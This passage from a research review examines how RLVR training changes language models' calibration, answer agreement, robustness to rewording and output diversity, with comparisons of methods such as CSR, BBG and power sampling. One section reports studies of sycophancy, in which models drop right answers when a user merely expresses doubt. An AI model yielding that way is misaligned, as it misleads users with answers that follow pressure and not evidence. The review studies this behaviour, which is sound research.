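| Qwen, CSR | 32.9 | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, before training | 42.9 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
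| Mistral, RLVR | 44.3 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral, CSR | 44.3 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR improved calibration and separation in all three models, while lowering accuracy by at most two points compared with RLVR. The improvement also appeared on question sets outside the training data, and it mostly held when Yu, Niu and colleagues computed confidence from the same answers in four other ways.

The reward for correctness is still necessary. With the agreement term alone, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, because a model that gets most questions wrong can earn almost the full reward by giving a different answer on each run. The combined reward can also favor wrong answers, because the agreement term has a weight of 1.2 by the end of training. If only one run in eight is right and the seven wrong answers all differ, the right run earns 1 and each wrong run earns 1.2. The update then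 makes the right answer less likely, which could reduce coverage on hard questions.

CSR's success shows that these models could have been better calibrated. It doesn't show that correctness-only rewards caused the miscalibration, since the models were poorly calibrated before RLVR and changed little during it. On questions it had never seen, a CSR model's answers agreed more when they were right and less when they were wrong, so the model must have had some information about which answers were likely to be right. A correctness-only reward does little to make that information affect how much the answers agree, because it gives no credit for spreading out wrong answers. High agreement after ordinary RLVR can therefore coexist with signs of uncertainty inside the model that its sampled answers don't reveal.

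## Does the answer hold when the wording, the reasoning or the challenge changes?

Repeating a prompt can't show whether the answer depends on the wording, because the wording is the same in every run. A model can give the same answer in 90% of runs either because its answer stays the same when the question is reworded or because it has a narrow habit, such as reacting to one phrase in the question.

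Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and a researcher puts the question to it in five wordings, many times each. In case one, every wording yields A in 90% of runs. In case two, three wordings yield A in 90% of runs and the other two yield B in 90%. Two runs on the same wording agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in both cases. Across different wordings, agreement is also 0.82 in case one. In case two, only 4 of the 10 pairs of wordings favour the same answer, and runs on the other six pairs agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average is

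(4 × 0.82 + 6 × 0.18) / 10 = 0.44

Sharpening the distribution of answers for each wording separately can raise agreement within a wording while lowering it across wordings. Suppose three wordings yield A 60% of the time and two yield B 60% of the time. The chance that two answers agree is then 0.52 within a wording and 0.50 across wordings. Raising each 60% to 90% lifts agreement within a wording to 0.82 but lowers agreement across wordings to 0.44. If all five wordings initially yield A 60% of the time, however, the same sharpening raises both to 0.82. A rise in agreement across wordings is therefore better evidence of a firmer view than a rise within one wording, but it isn't proof.

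Researchers can also start the model's reasoning differently to test whether the answer depends on its usual opening, or raise an objection to see whether the model keeps its answer. Repeating the training with another random seed can show whether the answer was due to chance in one training run. To attribute any of these results to RLVR, researchers have to test the same model before and after the training, and few have done so.

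### Rewording the question

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) ran a test much like the five-wordings example. They gave models a list of statements about who stands in front of whom and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. To reword the prompts, they changed statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the order of the names and statements. They used 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine line lengths, from 4 people to 1,024.

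They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on similar problems about other relations. The reward included a bonus for giving the same answer to different wordings of a problem, but Jiang and Zhai show that this bonus did not affect the updates, so the model learned only from whether its answers were right.

| Measure (%) | Base | Trained, seed 42 | Trained, seed 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 55.6 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
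| Accuracy, reworded | 53.3 | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| Same answer to a repeated prompt | 64.8 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Same answer to a reworded prompt | 57.3 | 73.3 | 67.3 |

Training made the answers more stable when the prompt was repeated or reworded, but much more so when it was repeated. Before training, the answer changed in 35.2% of repetitions and 42.7% of rewordings. With seed 42, training cut these rates to 6.3% and 26.7%, so rewording changed the answer about four times as often as repetition. Testing only with repeated prompts would therefore greatly overestimate how stable the answers had become.

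The problem was worst on lines of 256 people or more, where the seed-42 model's answers to the two wordings matched less often than they would have by chance, given its overall share of yes answers. Yet repetitions of the same prompt at those lengths must have agreed at least 81% of the time on average for the overall rate to reach 93.7%, so the model's answer was stable for each prompt but often changed with the wording.

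Agreement across wordings can mislead too. On lines of up to 32 people, Jiang and Zhai also found that the base model's most probable answer was yes for 96% of the original prompts and 92% of the reworded ones. The two answers must therefore have matched at least 88% of the time, although fewer than 60% were right. A model that defaults to one answer will give it however the question is worded, so a good test also needs questions whose right answers differ.

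This experiment covers one model, which answered without written reasoning. Jiang and Zhai trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. They repeated the original prompts but not the reworded ones.

#### Mathematics and images

*Beyond Compression* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three paraphrases of each of 100 competition mathematics problems, with 16 runs per paraphrase. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath base model produced at least one correct answer on every paraphrase for 5% of the problems, and the version DeepSeek had trained with GRPO did so for 20%. But the GRPO training had started from a fine-tuned model, and a copy of the base model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, without reinforcement learning, reached 21%.

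In 48 runs on the original wording, the GRPO model averaged 9.8 different answers per problem, compared with 28.6 for the fine-tuned copy, but it did not solve problems more consistently across paraphrases. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models had different fine-tuning data.

Their measure also doesn't distinguish sensitivity to wording from a low success rate. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of runs, whatever the wording. Sixteen runs on one paraphrase then have a 56% chance of including a success, but the chance of at least one success on each of three paraphrases is only 18%. The model would look fragile by this measure even though the wording doesn't affect its success rate.

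In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a vision-language model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. They kept the model's written reasoning, shuffled the answer options and asked for the answer again. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, the answer stayed the same in 31.4% of cases before GRPO and 49.8% after, while accuracy hardly changed.

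Part of that gain may reflect the option letters more than the model's views. The fine-tuned model's reasoning often ended with a phrase like "the answer is (C)", which points to the wrong option after the options are shuffled. But in another test in the same study, the share of responses whose final answer matched the reasoning, as rated by a judge model, fell from 82.3% before GRPO to 79.7% after.

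Other rewording studies can't isolate the effect of RLVR. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested only finished models, which on average gave the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70–85% of questions. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried five versions of the general instructions given to a small GRPO-trained model and found only modest changes in accuracy on MATH-500. But a model can score about the same on two wordings while getting different questions right. In Jiang and Zhai's tests, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one wording and 72% on the other, but it got exactly one of the two right in 33% of the pairs.

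### Starting the reasoning along a different route

RLVR can narrow the range of first steps in a model's solutions, so a trained model's runs might agree mainly because they begin alike. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared trained models with their base models on identical text and found the largest differences in token probabilities at the opening. When the experimenters made four base models begin with a selected phrase, all four started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy on MATH-500, though the training then added little for Qwen3-14B.

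Two other studies gave base models some of a trained model's choices. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the base model performed nearly as well as the full trained model when a simplified version of the trained model supplied the first 20 tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced a few decisions in the Qwen3-8B base model's runs with the trained version's decisions. With these replacements, single-run accuracy on 120 AIME problems was 27.2%, compared with 28.3% for the trained model, and pass@256 was higher than either model's.

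These experiments make the base model start like the trained one. Testing how robust the trained model's answers are requires making it start like the base model. Zhou and Li's trained model usually still reached the right answer from first calculations that only its base model had used, so many of its answers stay correct when the solution starts differently. Showing that RLVR made the answers more robust would also require the base model's success rate from the same openings.

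A harsher test makes the model continue from the start of a wrong response. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) ran this test on a base model and several trained versions, using 131 MATH500 questions. Each model continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of one of its own wrong responses, 32 times per opening. This makes the models' firmness harder to compare, because one model's mistakes may be easier to recover from than another's. Giving every model the same wrong openings would remove this problem.

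### Objecting to the answer

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can change its answer when challenged. In unsupported yielding, it drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information. In rational updating, it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Only unsupported yielding is evidence that the model holds a view weakly.

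A model can strongly prefer an answer in one prompt and still give it up when the user expresses doubt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. They measured how firmly a model held its answer to a multiple-choice question by that answer's lead in log-probability over a rival answer. Training after the base stage made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times as large. But when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models dropped 6% to 52% of their right answers even on the fifth of questions where the lead was largest. The base models that Yao and colleagues could test dropped almost none of these.

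Most of that change came from stages before RLVR. In two of the families, Tülu-3 and OLMo-2, RLVR was the last stage before release and followed DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, so comparing the DPO version with the released one nearly isolates the effect of RLVR. The lead didn't change at this stage in Tülu-3 and grew in OLMo-2, but OLMo-2 also dropped right answers more often. Neither result suggests that RLVR makes answers more resistant to challenge, although these models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

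*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to reason, these become two distinct tendencies, and correction becomes the larger effect. Researchers who count only changed answers could therefore mistake better checking for less firmly held answers.

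Studies of finished models show how much the kind of objection matters, but not what RLVR contributed. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled tests on 11 models and ranked the models by how often they changed their answers. The ranking for objections that asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to the ranking for objections that only expressed doubt. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose written reasoning stayed correct through several rounds of pressure while their answers became wrong. In such cases it is unclear whether the reasoning or the answer, if either, is the model's view.

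### Training again from another seed

The random seed affects which rollouts a model samples during training, so it could also determine which answer the trained model prefers. Suppose a base model is almost undecided between A and B on a question outside the training set. After training with one seed, it might answer A 90% of the time, and after training with another, it might answer B 90% of the time. Each trained model would have an agreement rate of 0.82, but an answer from one would match an answer from the other only 18% of the time.

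*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds for each of several RLVR methods. Every method left the model with fewer solution approaches than the base model had, by about four to seven times the standard deviation between seeds, so bad luck in a single run can't explain the loss. But this result doesn't show whether models trained with different seeds give the same answers. They could lose different approaches and still reach the same answers, or lose the same approaches and make different mistakes. Jiang and Zhai found that training widened the gap between repetition and rewording with both of their seeds, but that result also describes each model separately.

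### Reading the model's activations

A probe may find information about the answer that the model's output doesn't show. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) placed a probe between the reasoning and the answer on factual questions. The probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than the model's stated confidence had, but it mainly detected which questions the model could answer, not which of its sampled answers was right. Both studies used finished reasoning models, so neither can show whether RLVR put the information there.

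Jiang and Zhai probed their model before and after training. On short lines, the probe could read the right answer almost perfectly from the base model's activations, even though the model nearly always answered yes. They split the score for yes into a default, which is the same for every question, and a signal, which depends on the right answer. On the original wording, GRPO raised the signal from 0.63 to 3.60 and lowered the default from 1.58 to 1.37. On the reworded prompts, the signal rose almost as much, from 0.50 to 3.22.

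A lower temperature would have multiplied the signal and the default by the same factor. On short lines, RLVR therefore made the output depend more on information about the right answer, under both wordings, rather than only concentrating sampling. On lines of 256 people, however, the probe's AUROC for the trained model was 0.90 on the original wording and only 0.65 on the reworded one. Those figures come from 30 pairs of prompts, but they are consistent with the model's behaviour. Together, the results favour the interpretation that firmness differs from question to question.

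### The missing experiment

Few matched comparisons exist, and the clearest one tests yes-or-no answers without reasoning. The missing experiment would vary the wording, the reasoning and the challenge for reasoning models before and after RLVR. The SimpleRL-Zoo pairs would suit it because their training rewarded only correct answers, not format, as Yue and colleagues note. Training the 7-billion-parameter model at least three more times with different random seeds would show how much the seed affects the results.

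The test would also need a third condition, in which the base model is sampled at a temperature low enough that its answers to the same wording agree as often as the trained model's do. If the trained model's answers hold up no better than these when the wording, the reasoning or the challenge changes, concentrated sampling is enough to explain why they agree more often than the base model's do at its usual temperature.

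A test could reasonably use 300 new mathematics problems, each written in five wordings that people have checked for the same meaning. Each problem would also have a version with altered numbers and a different answer, to catch default answers. Running each wording 32 times would take 48,000 runs per model and give a standard error of at most 9 percentage points for an answer's share on one wording. Each model would also complete six supplied openings per problem, 16 times each: two from the base model, two from the trained model and two containing the same mistake.

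The DPO and released versions of Tülu-3 would be better for testing responses to objections, since models with only pretraining often can't hold a conversation. Yao and colleagues had to leave out one base model because it stopped answering with a letter. The researchers would continue eight finished runs per problem with each of three replies: a neutral request for the final answer, a bare objection, and a wrong answer that the user insists on. They would also give wrong runs a sound correction. They would let the models reason before answering and would report results separately for right and wrong first answers.

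The table shows what each reading predicts. One view is that nothing exists beyond the answer distribution for a single prompt. This view makes no prediction here, because any change to the wording, the reasoning or the challenge creates a new prompt.

| Measurement | Firmer view | Concentrated sampling | Depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across wordings | Higher than in the cooled base model | About the same as in the cooled base model | Higher on some kinds of problem only |
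| Answers from supplied openings | The usual answer returns more often than in the cooled base model | The usual answer returns no more often | Returns more often on some kinds of problem only |
| Right answers dropped after a bare objection, beyond those dropped after a neutral request | Fewer than before RLVR | As many as before RLVR | Fewer on some kinds of problem only |
| Models from different seeds | Favour the same answer | Often favour different answers where the base model was nearly undecided | Favour the same answer on some kinds of problem only |

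The sound correction checks the objection test. If RLVR makes a model keep more right answers when challenged but also reject more sound corrections, the model has become more stubborn in general, and the result is weak evidence of how well it holds any particular answer.

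## Can the spread be changed while accuracy stays the same?

Researchers can test the rival readings by changing a model's spread directly. If they can restore a trained model's lost spread without lowering its accuracy, the accuracy gain didn't depend on the narrowing. If they can match the trained model's accuracy by sharpening the base model's output without training, sharpening alone can explain much of the gain. Most of these experiments measured accuracy and coverage, not whether a model keeps its answer when the question is reworded or the answer is challenged, so they are better evidence about what accuracy requires than about how stable a model's answers are.

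### Raising the trained model's temperature

The simplest way to restore spread is to sample at a higher temperature. Yue and colleagues tried this with the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B, raising its temperature until its token-level entropy roughly matched that of the base model sampled at temperature 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

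Matching the entropy may not be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that at temperature 1 the base model starts on a certain route in 10% of runs and the trained model in 0.1%. At temperature 0.6, these shares fall to 2.5% and 0.001%. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 increases its share to 0.046%, and the chance that at least one of 1,024 runs starts on the route rises from 1% to 38%. But the route is still 54 times rarer than in the base model at temperature 0.6. Much of the added entropy goes to choices that training had left open, such as wording.

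Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's performance changed little with temperature, while the base model's fell at temperatures above 1.0. Token sampling from a trained model can therefore be more random without much loss of accuracy, at least on these benchmarks. But Zhou and Li found that changing the temperature lowered pass@1 on the Countdown puzzles.

### Penalizing drift and sampling larger groups

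The ideal solution with a KL penalty leaves the relative probabilities of correct outputs unchanged, so the penalty should protect coverage. Yue and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty with a weight of 0.001 to GRPO. Pass@1 was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it.

Such a small penalty could hardly have protected a rare route. If a model stops using a route that makes up 2% of its outputs and keeps its other outputs in the same proportions, the KL divergence is −log(0.98), or about 0.02. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.00002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. That explains why the penalty didn't help, but not why coverage fell further. The experiment tested only one weight, so a stronger penalty might still preserve coverage.

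Yue and colleagues also increased the number of runs per prompt from 8 to 32. A route with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of 8 but only 72% of groups of 32, so larger groups should reinforce rare routes more often. Pass@128 improved, although the base model still overtook the trained one. But they stopped training after 220 steps because of its cost, before pass@1 had levelled off. Shorter training also tends to preserve coverage, so the larger groups may not explain all of the improvement.

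### Holding up token-level entropy

Several methods try to prevent entropy collapse during training. Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance rule, proposed two that act on the few tokens contributing most to the collapse. Both calculate a covariance for each sampled token by multiplying how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. Clip-Cov leaves a small random share of the tokens whose covariance lies in a high range out of the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

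Yu and colleagues compared Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with four other methods. For the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.75%, although its final entropy was among the lowest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov had the best average, 35.72%. KL-Cov also had a higher pass@64 than DAPO on MATH500 (94.0% against 92.6%), but DAPO had the highest accuracy on that benchmark under greedy decoding.

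More entropy didn't reliably bring higher accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models reached 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. Clip-Cov failed at the larger model size, where its responses grew until they hit the length limit and the share containing a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so small differences in the rankings mean little.

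In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. They estimate how the update to each token will change entropy, then add up the increases and decreases separately. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, their method multiplies the entropy-lowering updates by 0.5 and the entropy-raising ones by 1.5, so that each total becomes 1.5. They report better accuracy and steadier entropy than with GRPO, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov for two base models on six mathematics benchmarks.

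Entropy also collapsed in GRPO with only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect. It fell from about 0.25 to near zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, just as in ordinary GRPO. This supports the earlier evidence that clipping isn't the main cause of the collapse.

Adding a reward for entropy is simpler, but Xu and colleagues warn that it raises entropy everywhere and can overwhelm the signal from correct answers. Preventing entropy collapse may also help little, since it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

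### Rewarding rare answers and different solutions

Song and colleagues rewarded variety in the final answers. Their basic method adds a bonus to a run according to N, the number of times the model has given that answer to the same question during training:

bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

An answer that has appeared once gets a bonus of 1, one that has appeared four times gets 0.5, and one that has appeared 100 times gets 0.1. A model could get this bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing a different number at the end. To prevent that, the bonus affects only the probability of the reasoning, not that of the final answer.

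Models trained with the basic bonus solved more training questions but didn't consistently do better on test questions. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the models to return to answers already marked wrong. A second version subtracts a constant, such as 0.5, so an answer starts to lose reward after its fourth appearance. Another version, called Batch, penalizes answers that repeat within the latest group of runs. These two versions skip the adjustment when every run in a group is right.

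Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B were trained for 700 steps with three random seeds, and the results were averaged over four mathematics test sets. The improved bonuses gave higher pass@k than GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32. One exception was Qwen's pass@1 at step 100 with the constant subtracted, although its pass@32 was much higher than GRPO's at that step.

When a question has only one right answer, any other answer is wrong, so a bonus for new answers mostly discourages the model from repeating the same mistakes. Accuracy still matched or exceeded GRPO's by the end, so the models evidently didn't need to agree on wrong answers to get more questions right. But the comparison with GRPO went only up to 32 runs, so it can't show whether the bonuses preserved the base model's coverage at hundreds of runs.

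Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, reward variety only among correct runs. They argue that extra token-level entropy mainly produces local randomness, not different lines of reasoning. Their bonus averages how much a run differs in meaning from the others in its group, as measured by a text-comparison model, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other run. The method also encourages token-level entropy in correct runs, most strongly in the most distinctive ones.

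With this bonus, a group in which all eight runs are right affects training, whereas it has no effect in ordinary GRPO. If seven runs earn the same small bonus and the eighth earns a slightly larger one, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages stay about the same even if the bonuses differ only slightly. Training therefore moves probability from common correct solutions to unusual ones. Wan and colleagues report higher accuracy and higher pass@k on several benchmarks.

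Diversity can also change without a detectable effect on coverage. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared several kinds of training on GSM8K. Some raised diversity and others lowered it, and each had the same direction of effect with all three seeds. The models clearly differed in pass@1, but not detectably in pass@8 or pass@32.

### Shifting training to unsolved problems

Other methods reward pass@k directly, and Wan and colleagues cite Walder and Karkhanis (2025) as an example. On a single problem, an exact update for pass@k pushes in the same direction as ordinary RLVR, but it is multiplied by the factor from the overtraining argument, k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate. For k = 8, this factor is about 120 times as large for a problem with a 1% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate. Such a reward can protect coverage by directing training away from solved problems,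 but it doesn't specifically reward finding a second method for the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues build on the same weighting in a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It averages the weight over all success rates that could have produced m successes in n runs, again treating every rate as equally likely beforehand:

weight(m) = k ∏ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), with j running from 1 to k − 1

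The method uses n = 8 and k = 16, which gives a weight of 6.0 to problems with no successes, 2.1 to those with one, 0.66 to those with two and 0.19 to those with three. It skips problems with four or more successes because their weights fall below its cut-off. It also multiplies the rewards for correct runs by 0.3.

The table compares BBG with W-RF, a plain policy gradient. Both give correct runs less weight, but only BBG favours unsolved problems. All models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

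| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
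| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the three larger benchmarks, BBG kept 86% to 93% of the single-run gain from 20 epochs of W-RF, and its pass@256 was at or just above the base model's. Its 10-point lead over the base model on AIME amounts to three problems. Stopping after five epochs also recovered much of the lost coverage.

Gaining the last few points of accuracy does seem to require giving up some coverage. GRPO's pass@1 was 1.9 points higher than BBG's on MATH500 and 2.5 points higher on OlympiadBench, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices some single-run accuracy. BBG also has to sample runs for problems that it then skips. Still, these results suggest that a model can get most of its accuracy gain without losing coverage.

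### Bringing back earlier weights

Zhou and Li tried to recover lost solutions without further training. In the final checkpoint of their PPO-trained Countdown model, they blended the weights of layers 20 to 28, near the output, with those from step 50. The blended model found 37% more of the valid solutions, with no loss in pass@1. A 37% rise from the final checkpoint's share of 0.111 would bring it to about 0.15, less than half of the 0.337 at step 50.

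Other changes worked less well. Prompting the model to use different methods didn't recover the lost solutions, and neither did forcing it to use a different operator. Drawing runs from several checkpoints did help, as did combining the checkpoints' token scores during reasoning.

The blended model recovered some variety with no change in accuracy, so at least some of the narrowing was unnecessary for this model's accuracy. But the recovered variety is in methods that all reach the same target number, so this doesn't show whether accuracy required agreement on a single answer. The result also comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on a puzzle where the first step matters unusually much.

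### Evolution strategies in place of GRPO

Evolution strategies change a model's parameters at random and keep more of the changes that raise its reward. Each update adds different random noise ε_i to the parameters θ to make N altered models, and scores each of them on training problems. With z_i as altered model i's reward relative to the others, in standard deviations, the update is

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ_i z_i ε_i

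where α sets the step size. The method doesn't need to calculate how each token's probability affected the reward.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, using 32 altered models per update to match the computation of GRPO with eight runs per prompt. They trained three already fine-tuned models on GSM8K, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on harder mathematics problems. In both settings, evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting model's. GRPO raised average pass@1 more than evolution strategies did, but its average pass@16 and pass@32 were lower. On GSM8K, GRPO fell below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

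Ba and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among the altered models. If two models solve a problem with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, one run from each has a 55% chance of at least one success, compared with 51% for two runs from a single model with the average success rate, 0.3. But the final model is a single model, and their proof that it inherits the advantage holds only under certain conditions.

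A simpler explanation for the other method's higher coverage could be its smaller gain in pass@1. Stopping GRPO training early also yields a smaller accuracy gain and preserves more coverage, so a fair comparison needs models with equal pass@1. Ba and colleagues also split the same training budget between the two methods, in either order, to combine GRPO's accuracy with the other method's coverage.

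### Sharpening the base model without training

The reverse test starts from the base model and concentrates its output without changing any parameters. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) do this by sampling from a power distribution. If the base model writes a complete response x with probability p(x), their method aims to produce it with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. They used α = 4, as did later experiments. At that value, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no answer key, so any gain must come from information already in the base model's probabilities.

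Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice without regard to what follows. Suppose a model can start with opening A, which has probability 0.40 and leads to a single response, or opening B, which has probability 0.60 and leads to three responses with probability 0.20 each. At temperature 0.25, the model chooses B 84% of the time, because B is the more probable opening. Under the power distribution with α = 4, it chooses A 84% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete response.

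For each possible next token, the power distribution's weight is

p(token)^α × Σ_f p(f | token)^α

where f runs over everything the model could write afterwards. The first factor is the same as at low temperature. The second is larger when the token leads to a few very probable continuations. It is 1 for A and only 1/27 for B in the example.

Computing that sum for a real model would require going through every possible continuation. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the rewrites come from the base model at temperature 1, the algorithm always keeps a version that is more probable than the current draft. It keeps one that is half as probable with probability (1/2)^(α−1), which is 1/8 when α = 4. To avoid long searches over complete responses,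 the algorithm extends the draft one block at a time and revises the text so far before adding the next block.

#### Results and cost

Karan and Du tested their sampler on three models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It nearly matched GRPO's single-run accuracy on MATH500 and could exceed it on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Mathematics is the fairer comparison because the GRPO models had trained on it. The sampler's responses also stayed varied over repeated runs, and its pass@k was well above GRPO's.

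If this result holds generally, much of the single-run gain from RLVR on such problems requires only that the model favour responses to which it already assigns high probability. The result also suggests that sharpening needn't reduce coverage, so RLVR's loss of coverage probably comes partly from other effects, such as training on some problems narrowing the output on others. However, with a limited number of revisions, each response may stay close to its first draft, and some of the variety could then come from the sampler not fully reaching its target distribution.

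The method generates about 43 times as many tokens as an ordinary run when a response fills all 16 blocks, because it makes 10 revisions per block and each revision rewrites half of the current text on average. Someone could instead use that many tokens to generate about 43 ordinary runs and take the majority answer.

#### Later tests

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reran the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems, using α = 4 and the same numbers of blocks and revisions as the calculation above. The table shows pass@1.

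| Method | 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 (%) | 30 problems from 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Power sampling | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 11.1 | 13.3 |

Power sampling did no better than ordinary sampling on the larger set and only about as well as greedy decoding on the smaller one. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favours probable responses can also favour repetition. A version that used less compute, revising only at positions chosen by a classifier, left accuracy (pass@1) almost unchanged but reduced coverage (pass@16) from 30.00% to 24.17%.

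These results don't directly contradict Karan and Du's, because the model was different and AIME is much harder than MATH500. On problems that a base model usually gets wrong, its most probable response is likely to be wrong too. Better samplers might also help. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) starts its rewrites where the model is most uncertain about the next token, and reports better results than when rewrites start at random positions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates its revisions at uncertain positions. It describes work by Ji and colleagues that avoids repeated revision by estimating the second factor in the formula from short trial continuations.

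The AIME results do suggest that RLVR can do more than make probable responses more common. In the same study, the base model of Qwen3-8B performed almost as well as the trained model when it was given a few of the trained model's decisions. Those decisions evidently carried information about which choices lead to right answers, and a sampler that uses only the base model's probabilities may not be able to recover that information.
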